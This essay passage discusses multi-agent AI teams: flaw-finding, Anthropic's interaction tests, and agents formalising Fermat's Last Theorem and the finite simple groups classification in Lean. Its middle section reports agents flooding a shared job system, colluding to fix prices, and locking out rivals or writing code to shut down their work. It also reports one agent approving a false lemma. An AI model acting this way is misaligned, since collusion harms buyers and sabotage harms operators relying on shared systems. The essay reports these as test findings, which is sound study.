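Teams did much better at finding security flaws in software, a search that agents can easily divide among themselves. A group of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so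 using both would have been worthwhile.

### Bounded parts, unbounded effects

Some of Anthropic's other tests weaken Drexler's argument about control. When agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity, each kept sending requests for its own jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A test of one agent would not have revealed this, because one agent could not have flooded the system.

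In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they quickly agreed on minimum prices. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

Three agents that received incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program behaved worse. They locked one another out and wrote software to shut down their rivals' work. The newest model again did better, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after an agent had used force. The situations were artificial, and the agents were all copies of one model, which probably made them behave more alike than a mixed group would. Still, the results imply that an engineer who has tested each service in a collection also has to test the services together.

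### Fermat's Last Theorem

The best evidence that narrow parts can add up to something very large comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first correct proof, published by Andrew Wiles in 1995, ran to 129 pages and relied on a large body of earlier work.

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only after someone has written out every step in its language. Mathematicians expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had done it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using 29,500 intermediate theorems. Wiles had already found the mathematics, and the agents made all of it checkable in Lean.

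Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, designed so that people and agents could build on each other's proofs. It holds a map of theorem statements and the smaller statements that each depends on. The work went roughly as follows:

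1. An agent took a statement that was too hard to prove directly and proposed smaller ones that would imply it.
2. Other agents usually checked whether the smaller statements were true as written.
3. An agent proved the original statement on the assumption that the smaller ones were true, and Lean checked this proof.
4. Other agents proved the smaller statements or split them again.

The agents often misjudged how hard the work would be. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a step they expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. One agent estimated that a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) would take a few days, but it needed one of the deepest results in the project.

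The agents also proposed false statements. On the last morning, one agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case worked. Another agent had computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone spent time on a proof.

Even perfect checks of each piece could not guarantee that the whole proof was sound. The platform checked each theorem separately, taking the statements below it as given, so in principle two theorems could have relied on each other and both passed. The team therefore recompiled everything elsewhere and confirmed that the map contained no loops. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, writes in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he also compiled the code and ran a separate checker.

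Buzzard notes that the new argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. Another team had already formalised a proof for the smaller odd primes, which the agents could use unchanged. They needed to know exactly what that team had proved, but not how the proof worked.

In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. One agent led and the other 999 helped, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). They had ordinary programming tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the earlier run.

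This was an easier job than the original. The agents started with 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem, and they also had 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The lead still had to divide the work between those milestones, so the result is good evidence that a general model can organise a very large team when someone has already set the milestones.

### The classification of finite simple groups

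In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them all, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

About 100 mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians formalised the whole proof in 24 days by directing dozens of agents. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books as sources for the finished version, which they organise around 100 milestones.

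| | Fermat, August | Classification, October | Fermat again, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million | About 1.9 million |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | Engineers and mathematicians | None |

The published proof was also assembled from parts, and the agents found faults where those parts met. Most were small, such as misprints and conditions that an author forgot to state. A forgotten condition matters because a later author may apply the theorem to a case it does not cover. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the new proof uses a different argument.

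### Why proofs divide so well

Each lemma has an exact statement, so the agent proving it and the agent using it can't interpret it differently. An agent also needs little context, because its work doesn't depend on how others proved their lemmas. Lean checks every proof, so failed attempts do no harm.

Other kinds of work have some of these advantages, but proofs seem special because Lean can also check the division itself. Before anyone proves the smaller statements, it can confirm that together they imply the larger one. If the agents divide the problem badly, they may find that a piece is false or too hard to prove, or that the pieces together don't imply the larger statement. In each case they have an unfinished proof rather than a finished one that is wrong, and they can try a different division.

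A team of agents writing a report on whether a shop should open a second branch might divide the work into rents, local competitors and staffing, and complete each part accurately. If none of them considered whether the new branch would take customers from the old one, the report would still be misleading. No check could have shown the team in advance that those three parts would not be enough to answer the question correctly.

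With Lean, people only have to check that the final statement means what they think it means. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mentions only whole numbers and powers. It is harder for the classification, which refers to families of groups with complicated definitions. In both projects, though, this check is a tiny part of the work.

### Who did the dividing

People had divided much of the work before the agents started. The Fermat agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. Axiom gave its agents an initial blueprint for the classification. Mathematicians had been breaking that problem into pieces since at least 1954, when Richard Brauer promoted a strategy for identifying simple groups. People also designed the split in MAKER and in Ought's experiments.

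But a published proof is far less detailed than Lean requires. The August agents wrote nearly all of the 29,500 statements, and humans wrote only the one-line goal and occasionally suggested what to do next. The AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication is even stronger evidence, because the model had no published argument to follow.

The agents that divided up the work were general. All 1,000 members of the November team, including the helpers with the narrowest jobs, ran the same model. The third objection to Drexler therefore seems right about today's systems. It weakens his proposal less than it first appears to, because he wanted bounded tasks, and general models can carry those out. But a company that splits up the work still depends on a general system unless people do the splitting.

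Dividing a problem also takes trial and error. The mathematics agents could learn within hours that a statement was false, but the CRUX agents had no such feedback.

### Other work with the same structure

Much of mathematics already has this structure. Days after releasing the classification, Axiom published a computer-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry (*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). The further a field is from mathematics, the less well it fits this structure. The ratings below are rough judgements.

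| Work | Can people state each part exactly? | Is there a checker for each part? | Do correct parts make a correct whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching code for security flaws | Yes | Usually | Yes, though some flaws may remain |
| Building a large program | Partly | Tests catch some mistakes | Not always |
| Reviewing thousands of medical studies | For finding and copying out results | A second reader | No, because someone has to weigh them |
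| Planning a new branch of a shop | Rarely | Rarely | No |

Engineers can move some programs up the table. When they write a new compiler, they can follow a written language standard and compare the compiler's output with that of an existing one. For software where mistakes are very costly, such as the code that encrypts bank transfers, they can write an exact specification and have a proof assistant confirm that the program meets it. AI should make this practical for many more programs by reducing the work of writing proofs.

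Someone still has to write the specification. Agents could prove that the shop's software never refunds more than £50, but not that £50 is the right limit.
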